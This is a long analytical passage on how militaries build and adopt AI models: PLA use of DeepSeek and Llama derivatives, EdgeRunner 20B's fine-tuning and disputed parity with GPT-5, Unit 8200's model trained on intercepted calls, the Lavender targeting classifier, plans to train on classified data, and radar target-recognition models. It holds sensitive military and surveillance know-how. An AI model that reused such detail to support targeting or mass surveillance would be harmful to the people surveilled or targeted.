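A model with a Chinese name can be built on an American one. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for export-controlled Nvidia chips to support research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B on how objects appear to infrared and other sensors. The laboratory may have meant DeepSeek's model of that size, which is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its R1 model.

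McFaul and Bresnick conclude that, as far as they know, China's best models come from its "leading commercial frontier AI labs—not the Chinese government". They would not know about a secret government model. They were also arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China, and that argument is strongest if the PLA depends on companies that need American chips. But the PLA wrote the notices itself, and they consistently name companies' models.

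### Military models with commercial ancestors

If China has a separate design for military language models, it would most likely be found among the models that developers present as military. Four of these are known or likely to derive from earlier models.

| Model | Developer | Base model | Basis for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Academy of Military Science and civilian universities | Meta's Llama, 13 billion parameters | The developers' paper |
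| Intelligence model in a 2024 patent | Research academy of the arms maker Norinco | ChatGLM | The patent, which does not prove use |
| Tuotian | TRS, a data company | DeepSeek, from 2024 | Company reports |
| Tianji | DataExa, a software company | Probably ChatGLM and later Qwen | Press release, video, patent and matching sizes |

The evidence is clearest for ChatBIT, whose developers named its base model themselves and had no obvious reason to credit an American company falsely. In June 2024, researchers from two institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described how they had used Meta's Llama to develop a model for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from openly available material. Meta had designed and pretrained the network. The researchers said ChatBIT could support intelligence analysis, strategic planning, simulation training and command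 decisions, but they also wrote that existing language models invented too much for direct use in this work. Haver does not report that any PLA unit adopted ChatBIT, and at 13 billion parameters it was small even for 2024.

The Norinco patent explains in more detail how engineers would make such a model. The Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, Norinco's research arm, applied for it in October 2024 and received it in May 2025. The engineers start with a military model based on ChatGLM. They build nine datasets from open sources, human agents, intercepted signals, maps, satellite images, and technical studies of weapons.

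They use this material in two ways. They put the latest intelligence into a searchable database that supplies passages for the model's input, as in systems like Maven. They also fine-tune the model on sample instructions and answers that they prepare and military specialists check. They use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a relatively small number of parameters and leaves most of the original weights unchanged. Users then fill in templates that specify the model's role, the instruction, the context, the input data and the form of the answer.

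Commercial developers were using all of these techniques by 2024. Only the reports from agents and intercepts would be hard for a company to match, and the patent does not establish that Norinco had such reports or trained the model. In November 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science had written that intelligence on foreign defence technology lacked both specialised language models and enough text to train them, partly because state secrets were difficult to use for training.

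PLA institutes filed similar applications. In December 2024 the academy's information research centre proposed fine-tuning a general model to write Chinese briefs from English-language websites. It mentioned Llama, ChatGLM, Qwen, BLOOM (an open model from the international BigScience project) and a model from the Chinese company Baichuan. The academy's War Research Institute wanted a model to turn internet reports of political and economic events into datasets, and discussed fine-tuning it through OpenAI's GPT-3.5 interface. This would have sent the training examples to an American company's servers, which is conceivable for public news but not for secret reports.

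These patents sometimes name models that the inventors did not use. An application from the academy's Systems Engineering Institute lists ChatGPT, Claude and three Google DeepMind models (Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow). DeepMind never released those three, so the institute is very unlikely to have run them. Applicants often list examples to make a patent broader. A described procedure, such as Norinco's fine-tuning of ChatGLM, is better evidence of use than a name in a list.

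TRS launched Tuotian in June 2023. According to its annual report, it adopted a DeepSeek model as Tuotian's foundation in April 2024, and it later added R1. The company says buyers of Tuotian's open-source intelligence version include several defence departments, the PLA National Defence University and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university. Haver relies on this claim to judge that the PLA is likely using DeepSeek for intelligence.

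### Tianji

Tianji is the Chinese military model most likely to have its own design. DataExa launched it in 2023 and calls it China's first military large model. The company says it trained Tianji in several rounds on years of military intelligence data and that the model serves more than 70 military purposes. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes versions with 7 billion, 14 billion, 72 billion and more than 130 billion parameters that can run alongside other language models, including DeepSeek.

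Pretraining the largest version, with 130 billion parameters, from scratch would have taken about 2 × 10^24 operations, roughly 3.5 times the training compute of Chinchilla. This estimate uses the 6ND rule and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, or 2.6 trillion tokens in total. A small company could have rented that much computing power, but DataExa's own publicity suggests that it used a cheaper method.

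In October 2023 DataExa said it had developed Tianji on a software platform that included ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM. A month later its promotional footage showed the intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM. In September 2024 the company applied for a patent on a way to fine-tune a military model, with Qwen as the pretrained base. The model sizes also match those of Qwen and GLM models. Alibaba has released Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, and Zhipu and Tsinghua released a GLM model with 130 billion in 2022. Sizes alone do not identify a model, and DataExa may have changed the base more than once, but four matches would be unlikely if the company had designed its own networks.

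The hardware is also what an ordinary model would need. The largest version apparently needs six of Huawei's Ascend 910-series chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each, or 384 gigabytes in all. At the common two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 130-billion-parameter model take up 260 gigabytes, which leaves room for the text the model is processing.

Most of what is known about Tianji's use comes from the vendor. According to China: Technosphere, a PLA theatre command uses it to organise ammunition transport, and an academy uses it to plan attacks on targets that may soon move. With Tianji, a joint operations centre supposedly needs only eight seconds to assess a threat, assign targets and assess the damage. Nobody can assess damage before a weapon arrives, so the eight seconds must refer to computing time or a simulation. Some of DataExa's advertised sample questions are simple, such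 as which radars the aircraft carrier USS George Washington carries.

One procurement record shows that DataExa supplied a training platform based on a large model to a customer in Changsha, possibly NUDT. The record confirms the sale but not the claims about speed. In March 2026 the company launched MilClaw, a military version of the publicly available AI agent OpenClaw, so it also adapts existing products when it builds the software around the model.

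### What PLA authors think of DeepSeek

DeepSeek has influential supporters in the Chinese defence establishment, including researchers at NUDT and the Chengdu Aircraft Design Research Institute. According to Cheung and Lau, PLA experts describe it as an evolving "system architecture", with a large reasoning model at the centre surrounded by modules for particular military fields. They imagine this system being used throughout the PLA's command, communications and reconnaissance. They evidently use "architecture" to mean the surrounding software and its connections, since the network at the centre is DeepSeek's.

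Supporters value DeepSeek's low demand for computing power and its ability to run on Huawei's chips. According to an NUDT paper, training DeepSeek takes about 40% less energy than training systems of GPT-4's class, at equal accuracy. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training energy, so the comparison relies on an estimate at best. NUDT researchers also expect DeepSeek to combine data from radars, satellites and drones for electronic warfare, though this is a forecast rather than a test result.

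Another paper says DeepSeek is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4, so it can run on small platforms such as drones. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and the full DeepSeek model is too large for a small drone in any case. DeepSeek-V3 uses only a fraction of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, but the next token may need different ones, so the computer has to keep them all readily available. At one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes, far more than the memory of a small drone's computer. A distilled model with a few billion parameters could fit, but it would be much less capable.

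Authors at the PLA Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy are more sceptical. They also say that R1 is too large for small autonomous platforms in the field and, according to Cheung and Lau, consider V3 more compact and better suited to such platforms. There must be a mistake somewhere, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, and the two have the same number of parameters. Their more useful criticism is that V3 reasons less deeply than R1 and sometimes makes unstable or dangerous tactical suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

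Defence research institutes also reported that response times fluctuated and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. Their samples were small, which weakens favourable results as well as unfavourable ones. If a model plans 20 simulated strikes without a dangerous suggestion, the true rate of such suggestions could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. A commander who relied on the model for hundreds of decisions would want a much larger test.

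Other PLA analysts worry that open publication helps an enemy study or manipulate the model, and that officers may lose effective control over lethal decisions whose reasoning they cannot follow. Supporters propose federated verification (checks shared among several parties), watermarks to trace the model, and multifactor authentication for its users. These measures would help against theft and tampering but would do little to prevent badly chosen targets, which is why even some institutions that favour DeepSeek want humans to keep the authority to decide.

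A searchable database like the one in Norinco's patent largely solves a problem raised in an August 2024 article in the official newspaper *PLA Daily*. The article argued that large models can draw only on their training data and so cannot replace up-to-date intelligence. A model with such a database can still misread what the search finds.

The critics treat DeepSeek much like a supplier's product, asking whether it fits the equipment and whether its publisher's openness is a risk. Researchers with access to a better military model would have less reason to discuss DeepSeek this way. But people who publish in open journals may not know what models a secret programme has.

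### From requests to fielded systems

A notice shows that someone in the PLA wanted a system. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models, but most of their evidence is requests, and they acknowledge that it does not support comprehensive claims about adoption. According to IANS, the congressional committees did not identify a live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. Their report has a classified annex, so they may know more than they published.

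Among hundreds of likely references to generative AI, Haver found only three likely cases of the PLA or the defence industry buying or seeking it for intelligence. One buyer wanted to collect and analyse internet data, and another wanted early warning of infectious disease. The third, a research institute of the state shipbuilder, wanted tools for intelligence on science and technology that would support an "OpenAI interface". Haver thinks this probably indicates OpenAI's technology, but many other developers' models accept requests in the same format. Another fifteen cases were plausible, but the documents were too vague to confirm them.

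Contract awards are somewhat better evidence because they show that a purchase went ahead. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computers with Huawei chips. For AI as a whole, however, CSET found that 11 of the 15 leading winners in 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to defence. The difference may partly reflect timing, since those awards came before the rush for DeepSeek. It may also reflect the work involved, because an ordinary IT company can install a downloaded model on a server, while a radar or a command network needs specialist engineers.

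A few reports describe actual use. In 2025 a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) refers to documented work on a DeepSeek-powered system by a Chinese firm and PLA Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan. CW Pakistan (2026) reported on a paper by an NUDT team that had embedded an AI agent in a command platform for battalions. That would be closer to the battlefield than anything in the notices, but the account is second-hand and based on the developers' own paper, and engineers can build such an agent on any capable language model.

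The notices are also a biased sample. Probasco and colleagues explain that the PLA published them to attract bids from Chinese companies, especially ones that had not worked for it before. The PLA would naturally ask such companies for commercial technology. The sample excludes classified purchases, and a military laboratory that pretrained its own model would not need to advertise for one. Research papers are limited by publication delays. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, estimates that Chinese academic and military journals publish research one to two years after it is done. A network the PLA designed in 2025 might therefore be absent from the literature even if nobody was trying to hide it.

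Some of the PLA's most secretive staff may also be turning to a commercial developer. The committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force, which is thought to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare, had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

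## Language models trained on military and intelligence data

Norinco's patent describes a plan to fine-tune a standard model on secret intelligence. The benefit of training on military or intelligence data depends on the material. Military manuals contain facts that a general model may not have learned, and recorded phone calls can teach it a dialect, but no archive contains records of a major war between modern powers.

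### How EdgeRunner AI built a military model

EdgeRunner AI, a US company, sells language models that run on laptops, phones and local servers without a network connection. In October 2025 its researchers published *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), one of the more detailed accounts of how to make a military language model. They started from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight transformer with about 20 billion parameters that OpenAI had already designed and pretrained.

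The team collected military documents and web pages and used language models to turn them into questions and answers for training. One model summarized each document. A second read the document a piece at a time, with the summary for context, and wrote several questions and answers about each piece. For example, it might turn a page on evacuating casualties into a question about which patients to evacuate first, paired with the manual's answer. A third model checked each pair for clarity and accuracy, then accepted, corrected or discarded it. This left 1.6 million records.

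Fine-tuning on these records had to add knowledge without damaging the model's existing abilities, and the team needed more than 40 runs to find good settings. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had to be very low. When the researchers raised it tenfold and kept the other listed settings the same, the model made more than four times as many errors on infantry questions. Training on small batches of examples disrupted its reasoning. Adding worked reasoning from a larger OpenAI model to each record made the results worse every time the team tried it. The final version was trained on the full set of records ten times. It was compared with the original model on six public tests of general ability, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and did significantly worse in only one of the 18 comparisons, on school mathematics at the lowest reasoning effort.

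All of this is ordinary commercial practice, including the free software the team used for training. On a MacBook Air, the original gpt-oss-20b produces about 23 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. A soldier could use a model of this size without a connection to a data centre.

### Whether it matches GPT-5

FitzGerald and colleagues claim that EdgeRunner 20B has "military task parity" with GPT-5, which was then one of the best commercial models. They tested this on four sets of questions. A former US Army cyber expert wrote 142 questions on cyber operations without AI assistance. The other three sets cover combat arms (mainly infantry), combat medicine and general military knowledge. Language models helped to produce these, and three Army officers checked them. Both models wrote free-text answers, which were marked by another language model, Selene 1. The company Atla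 had trained Selene 1 for marking, starting from Meta's Llama.

The table shows how many more or fewer errors EdgeRunner 20B made than GPT-5 at the same level of reasoning effort, calculated from the published figures. "Win" and "loss" mark differences that were statistically significant by the paper's threshold (p < 0.05).

| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
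| Combat arms | 180 | 5% fewer, tie | 27% fewer, tie | 35% fewer, win |
| Combat medic | 446 | 8% fewer, tie | 32% more, tie | 69% more, loss |
| Cyber | 142 | 24% more, tie | 39% more, tie | 9% fewer, tie |
| General knowledge | 5,000 | 5% more, loss | 5% fewer, win | 5% fewer, win |

That makes three wins, seven ties and two losses. The researchers count the ties as matches "with 95%+ statistical significance", which misreads the test. A tie means only that the test didn't detect a difference, and a small test often misses a large one. On the cyber questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, with a p-value of 0.42. Given that p-value, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than half of GPT-5's to more than twice as high.

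To demonstrate parity, the team would have had to choose a margin in advance, such as 10% more errors, and show that all plausible values of the difference fell within it. Only the general set is large enough for that, and its differences of about 5% in either direction support rough parity on general questions. The other wins and losses are less certain, because with twelve comparisons one or two may pass the significance threshold by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, which one win and two losses meet.

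The company also does not publish the absolute scores behind these percentages. If GPT-5 got five of the 142 cyber questions wrong, 39% more wrong answers would be about two questions. On a harder test, the same percentage could mean dozens.

Another difficulty is that about 98% of the questions are in three sets that the company made with the same pipeline as the training data, although with substantially different instructions. The researchers removed identical and nearly identical questions and answers, which stops the model from reciting an answer it has already seen. But training and test questions could still come from the same source documents. EdgeRunner 20B may have been trained on other questions about the same page of the same manual, and learned to phrase its answers much like the reference answers, which a judge comparing the two could reward. The cyber set avoids this problem,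 and EdgeRunner 20B had no clear advantage on it. However, the model also did badly on the medical questions, which came from the pipeline, so familiarity with the format cannot fully explain the results.

GPT-5 apparently answered from memory, since the researchers gave neither model any instructions beyond the question. In practice, a soldier could let either model search the manuals before answering, as EdgeRunner AI's own product does. A more useful trial would give both models the same searchable manuals and include the unmodified gpt-oss-20b, which is missing from the main military comparison. The company has an interest in the outcome because it sells the military model. It keeps the questions secret for national security reasons but invites US service members and civil servants to audit them.

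Even a fair examination would measure knowledge, not fitness for operations. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to general tests of AI models on these grounds in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They note that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use and have no single test for vehicles in general. Engineers of safety-critical systems also work to numerical limits on failure. The strictest level that Khlaaf and Myers West list allows a system to fail in at most 0.01% of the cases in which it has to act. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, six times the number of questions in EdgeRunner AI's largest test.

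The paper is much stronger evidence about architecture than about parity, because the developers, like ChatBIT's, named their base model themselves.

### Unit 8200's model of spoken Arabic

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic surveillance unit, had material that even a determined company could not obtain, unlike most of EdgeRunner AI's documents. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that the unit was building a large language model from intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that it existed, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had begun to use it.

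Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who described himself as the project's leader, had spoken about it at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024. Sayedoff said that the army set up a team to explore generative AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or allow it to be installed on an offline system. The models available at the time could handle formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. The army therefore decided to build its own from "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic". The Jerusalem Post reported that the material included Lebanese dialects as well as Palestinian Arabic.

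A model learns a dialect by predicting the next word in ordinary speech, so a call in which someone asks a friend to come outside is useful training material even though it has no intelligence value. Transcripts of such conversations are scarce on the internet. The training set was large because the unit surveilled people whom nobody suspected of a crime, and this surveillance is also the main objection to it. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told the reporters that the army was using highly personal information to train a tool that could later help establish suspicion.

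One source said the model had learned from 100 billion words. If each Arabic word makes about two tokens, that is 200 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, this would suit a model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by 2024 standards. Training it would take about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, or 2% of Chinchilla's training compute. But developers also use around 200 billion tokens for mid-training, so the unit could instead have continued training a much larger open-weight model on the intercepts. That would have made more sense if officers wanted to question the chatbot in Hebrew or have it reason about what it read. The published accounts do not describe the network or indicate whether the unit began with an existing model.

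After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the Israeli army called up reservists who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. One security source said they brought knowledge that had been accessible "only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide". Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of its employees had worked on the project during their reserve duty. The team had made little progress before the reservists arrived, which would not have happened if Unit 8200 had a better method of its own. The Israeli case suggests that the military and commercial developers use the same training method, though the evidence comes from interviews and a lecture rather than technical documents.

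The unit still relied on outside suppliers. The Israeli army later used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. In September 2025, Microsoft ended some of the unit's access to its technology because the unit had stored Palestinian phone calls on Azure, according to a Guardian article included in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). This does not show that the language model itself depended on Azure.

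Unit 8200 already had smaller language models that transcribed calls, translated them into Hebrew, sorted messages and searched for keywords, so commanders in the West Bank could read intercepts without knowing Arabic or asking the unit's translators. According to two sources, the army used these tools to find people who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Intelligence sources said arrests had increased significantly as a result. Some sources worried more about the number of arrests the models made possible than about their accuracy.

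### Why Lavender and Gospel are different

Articles about AI in Gaza often mention this language model together with Lavender and Gospel, which do a different job. The army used those two systems to choose targets. Lavender is a classifier, a program that takes facts about a case and returns a score or a category. It rated people by characteristics it had learned to associate with membership of a militant group, and the army used the ratings to list tens of thousands of people to kill. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Less is publicly known about how it works, but recommending items from a database does not require a foundation model, and neither system is known to be one.

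Engineers have built classifiers for decades, and banks use them to spot fraudulent payments. A developer gives the program examples with known answers, such as the phone records of people already identified as militants and of people who are not, and it learns which combinations of features separate the two groups. Training a classifier takes far less computing power than training a language model. A state could therefore build its own version of Lavender without frontier models or advanced chips, but it would need surveillance records and a list of known militants.

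The two kinds of system also fail in different ways. According to +972 Magazine, the army knew that Lavender had an error rate of 10%. If that means that one in ten of the people it marked was not a militant, a list of 20,000 names would contain about 2,000 such people. Sources said that soldiers often approved the results as a formality. A language model has no comparable figure, because its error rate changes with the question. It may report that two people met when they never did, in a sentence that reads exactly like a correct one. An intelligence service can use both kinds of system, for example by having a language model extract facts from phone calls and a classifier score the people involved. Any errors the language model makes then become part of the evidence used for the scores.

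### The Pentagon's plan to train on secrets

Anthropic adapted Claude Gov to classified work but has not said that it used classified material to do so. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, an accredited data centre would hold the data and a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with security clearance would see it only in rare cases. The official said the Pentagon would first test how well models performed with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

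Training on secret reports would be a change in method for these models on classified networks. Until then, they could read the reports but did not learn from them. After training, the material would be part of their weights. A model trained on thousands of old battle-damage assessments might recognise a pattern that no single report mentions. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that such a model might also give better answers about situations that resemble secret past events.

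The drawback is that a model's weights carry no security markings. Intelligence agencies divide secrets into compartments and show people only what they need for their work. A database can enforce these limits for each document, but a trained model stores everything it learned in the same set of numbers. Its developers cannot list what it memorised or reliably remove one report. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole department shared one such model, people could receive information above their clearance. Such a leak would be within the government, since the public would have no access to the model.

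*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs Unstructured. An analyst who covers Iraq should not read secret agents' reports on Chinese military technology, but could ask a model trained on those reports for the agents' real names. Unstructured prepares government files for a safer kind of system, which keeps secrets in separate libraries and, as in Maven, searches only those the user may see. Many such systems delete the questions and answers when the session ends.

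An agency that grants access to each of ten compartments separately has 1,024 possible combinations of access. A single model can serve all of them if the secrets stay in separate libraries, but an agency that trained on the secrets would in principle need a different model for each combination. It could reduce the number by training a small set of extra parameters for each compartment and loading only those a user is cleared for, though nobody has shown that this would satisfy a security officer. It could also train only on material that all of the model's users may see, but this would exclude much of what makes the data valuable.

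Companies that sell document search as an alternative to training have a reason to stress the dangers of training. One of them, Ask Sage, which gives government staff access to commercial models and their own restricted documents, had 14,000 teams as subscribers across 27 US agencies. But search has limits that training does not. It retrieves passages, so it works well for facts and poorly for skills. A model that could not already follow fast, colloquial Palestinian Arabic would not have learned to do so from any number of retrieved transcripts. The case for training on secret data is therefore strongest for dialects, unusual file formats and sensor data. Search is better for names, places and plans, because they change quickly and are the most damaging to leak.

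There appears to be no public report that the training has begun. In September, Vincent reported that the Pentagon's classified systems were moving from one commercial supplier to others. The department has the contracts it would need for the training. In 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for "frontier AI projects", according to DefenseScoop (2026). Its May 2026 agreements also included Reflection, which develops open models. The department could in principle train an open model itself without ever showing the data to the developer. It could also do so without announcing it, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that the training hasn't begun.

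An earlier project may have come close to training a model on sensitive government data. Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* reported in May 2025 that the government had hired OpenAI to build tools on smaller, more unusual datasets. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, cited the company's work on nuclear weapons safety for US national laboratories, which involved very sensitive data. Baker did not say whether the model was trained on those data or only received them as input inside the laboratories' secure systems.

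Even after a government settles the security question, it has to turn its records into training data. Dan Tadross of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers, said that during his time with the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, military databases might record that an aircraft had changed its route but not why, because the explanation was in a chat system and nobody had saved it. A model trained on such records would not learn how commanders decided to change a route. David Wiltse, the chief data and AI officer of US European Command, said most of the data his command needed came from other organisations. The command took eight to ten months to go from about three main data sources to about 200 live ones.

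### The case for purpose-built military models

Several startups argue that giving general models better data will not be enough. The most ambitious is Smack Technologies, which calls itself "the first frontier AI lab for national security". Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator, founded it with Clint Alanis, who served in the same command. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, Markoff argues that "there is no training set for World War Three" and that the manuals don't contain the necessary knowledge either. If he is right, neither EdgeRunner AI's method nor the Pentagon's classified archive could supply that knowledge.

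Markoff's second argument is that language models are bad at planning in space and time. In a large attack, aircraft, sensors and missiles start from different places and have to arrive in a fixed order. Suppose two missiles must hit within ten seconds of each other, and one flies for 600 seconds and the other for 240. The second must launch 350 to 370 seconds after the first. That calculation is easy, but a real plan has hundreds of such conditions, and they depend on the same limited supply of tankers and escorts. If one sensor fails, many of the times change. A language model produces likely text and has no built-in check that all the conditions hold. Markoff says planners need three to four days to plan one wave of such an attack and should be able to do it in minutes or less.

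Smack trains its AI by reinforcement learning in a simulated war. In Cerebral Valley's *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance*, Markoff explains that the company interviews officers with recent experience and builds a starting scenario from their knowledge and from models of the physics. The officers then watch the simulation frame by frame and point out what would never happen. Once they accept a scenario, the software generates thousands of variations, and the AI learns by fighting in them. Computing exact physics for every sensor and aircraft would take too long, so Smack relies on the officers' judgement where its physics models are inexact.

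The result may well be a different kind of model from Claude or ChatGPT, but not necessarily from all civilian AI. Researchers outside the military have trained game-playing agents in simulators for years, and Markoff says Smack uses "modern reinforcement learning algorithms". Smack has not published its network design. Markoff says the company's advantage lies in the simulator and the knowledge it contains. A rival state could use the same algorithms but would have to build a simulator from its own officers' experience.

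The simulator is also the most likely source of failure in this approach. An AI trained in one learns to win under its rules, including any that are wrong. If Smack's officers misjudge how Chinese commanders would react, thousands of variations will repeat the mistake, and there is no record of a comparable war to expose it. Markoff acknowledges that experts' knowledge, including his own, becomes less relevant after they leave the service. Large exercises could partly check the simulator, but they also rest on assumptions about the enemy.

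Markoff's criticism of general models is also somewhat too strong. A language model can translate a commander's request into a list of conditions, pass them to conventional scheduling software and explain the answer, so it does not have to work out the timetable itself. Planners could therefore combine a commercial model with a specialised optimiser. Smack's product might beat this combination, particularly at repairing a plan in seconds, but the company has not published a comparison.

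Stone reported in August 2026 that the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory and the Joint Fires Network had given Smack prototype contracts. The company said they were worth more than seven figures in total. Smack's planning system, Omega, was meant to help the Marines decide what to strike and adapt when a weapon or sensor became unavailable. Smack was raising $61 million, after raising $32 million in March, and had grown from 19 employees in April to 51. Those sums can pay for a specialised model but are small compared with the budgets of companies that pretrain frontier models. The prototype contracts are not evidence that Omega works in combat.

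Other startups make a more modest case. Jason Rathje of the AI company webAI told Defense One that military organisations want systems for particular tasks, such as logistics or maintenance, and control over the model, the data and the computers. They also need models that work when an enemy has cut the connection to the cloud. OpenAI's contract for classified networks rules out using its models this way. These are good reasons to buy from a specialist, but they concern fine-tuning, software and hardware.

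Sherman Williams, whose firm AIN Ventures invests in defence startups, said most of these companies "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI" but are building tools that make open-source models usable in classified settings. He thinks a model that is 85% as capable as GPT-5 and runs on a poor network at the front is better than GPT-5 in a data centre that troops cannot reach. His account is credible because investors usually prefer to overstate how original their companies are, and it fits EdgeRunner 20B.

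EdgeRunner AI may go on to train a model whose weights do not come from a commercial one. FitzGerald and colleagues wrote that they were experimenting with pretraining on their own military corpus and studying models with as few as 500 million parameters. A model that small would be for narrow tasks on small devices, and the company has not indicated that it would use an unusual architecture.

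## Models for satellite, radar and signals data

A state is more likely to need its own neural network for sensor data than for text. Satellites, radars and radio receivers produce measurements that look very different from web pages or ordinary photographs, and armed forces own many of the best sensors. Several laboratories, some military, have published models for such data in enough detail to show what they changed.

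### Why sensor data is difficult

The vision transformer is now the standard civilian starting point for working with images. It cuts a picture into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and applies attention to the patches as a language model does to tokens. Versions trained on photographs take three colour values per pixel, but a commercial satellite may record eight spectral bands, and a typical radar image has one brightness value per pixel.

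The objects of interest are also small. At three metres per pixel, a 15-metre boat is only five pixels long. A network that repeatedly shrinks the image can lose the boat.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) has a further problem called speckle. A SAR sensor on an aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses and combines the echoes it receives along its path into an image, so it works at night and through cloud. Each pixel adds up echoes from many small surfaces, which reinforce or cancel one another at random. An even field of grass therefore looks grainy. Speckle multiplies the true brightness instead of adding to it:

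x = s × n

Here x is the measured value, s is the brightness without speckle, and n is a random number with an average of one. In an image made from a single look at the scene, the typical random error is as large as the brightness. Averaging four independent looks halves the error.

Labels are scarce too. Almost anyone can label a photograph of a dog, but it takes a trained analyst to tell one armoured vehicle from another in a radar image, and governments keep many of the images secret.

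### How SARATR-X works

SARATR-X is a foundation model for recognising vehicles, ships and aircraft in radar images. All but one of its developers worked at NUDT, the Chinese military university whose researchers have also written about DeepSeek. The model uses HiViT, a published variant of the vision transformer (Li, Yang and colleagues, *SARATR-X*, 2024). It has 66 million parameters and first divides each image into patches of only 4 by 4 pixels, which helps it retain information about small targets.

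The team used self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels. The network learns to predict hidden parts of an image, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. For the first stage, the team saved time by downloading weights that others had already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs. The second stage used about 187,000 radar images from 14 public datasets. Some of the datasets came from the US government, including one of military vehicles from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and another from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

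The main adaptation to radar is in what the network has to predict. A network that predicts pixel values is penalised for failing to guess the speckle, which is random. SARATR-X predicts edges instead. For each point, the software averages the brightness of the areas to the left and right and takes the logarithm of their ratio. It does the same for the areas above and below, then combines the two results:

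G = √(G_H² + G_V²), where G_H = log(M_left / M_right) and G_V = log(M_above / M_below)

Averaging smooths out some of the speckle. Taking a ratio gives an edge the same value in bright and dark areas, so one between brightness levels of 200 and 100 counts the same as one between 20 and 10. Subtraction would give 100 and 10, exaggerating the random variation on bright metal surfaces. The software repeats the calculation with windows 19, 27 and 35 pixels wide to suit targets of different sizes.

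The researchers tested the pretrained network by freezing it and training a simple classifier on its output, using five labelled images for each of 25 types of target. Accuracy was 53.0% after pretraining on photographs alone, 64.9% after radar images alone and 71.5% after both. Pretraining on both to predict edges instead of pixels raised accuracy to 76.5%. In a separate test, a network pretrained only on radar images to predict edges reached 76.0%. The downloaded civilian weights therefore added almost seven points when the network predicted pixels, but only half a point when it predicted edges, which suit radar better.

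On MSTAR, DARPA's dataset of ten types of military vehicle, SARATR-X identified 85.2% of vehicles correctly after one labelled example of each type, compared with 80.7% for the best earlier method. Its gains were often smaller when it also had to find the object in a larger scene. For example, it scored 57.3 on one broad detection test, compared with 56.4 for an earlier model by some of the same researchers. The team pretrained it on only eight Nvidia RTX 3090 cards, which are made for gaming computers.

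The university's next version, *SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), separates the radar-specific part from the network even more clearly. It uses an existing transformer, iTPN, with its internal design unchanged. The knowledge of radar goes into the training target, which combines structure at six scales with learned weights. With the same network, replacing pixel prediction with this target raised accuracy on MSTAR from 71.7% to 93.4% after one example of each type. The score for detecting ships rose only from 68.3 to 69.4. Pretraining used about 320,000 images and eight Nvidia A800 chips.

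The researchers also report that speckle disturbs the new target about a hundred times less than raw pixels. This probably overstates the improvement, because their formula compresses the target's values into a narrow range, which makes any change look smaller. The gain in accuracy with an unchanged network is better evidence.

### The US Air Force's alternative

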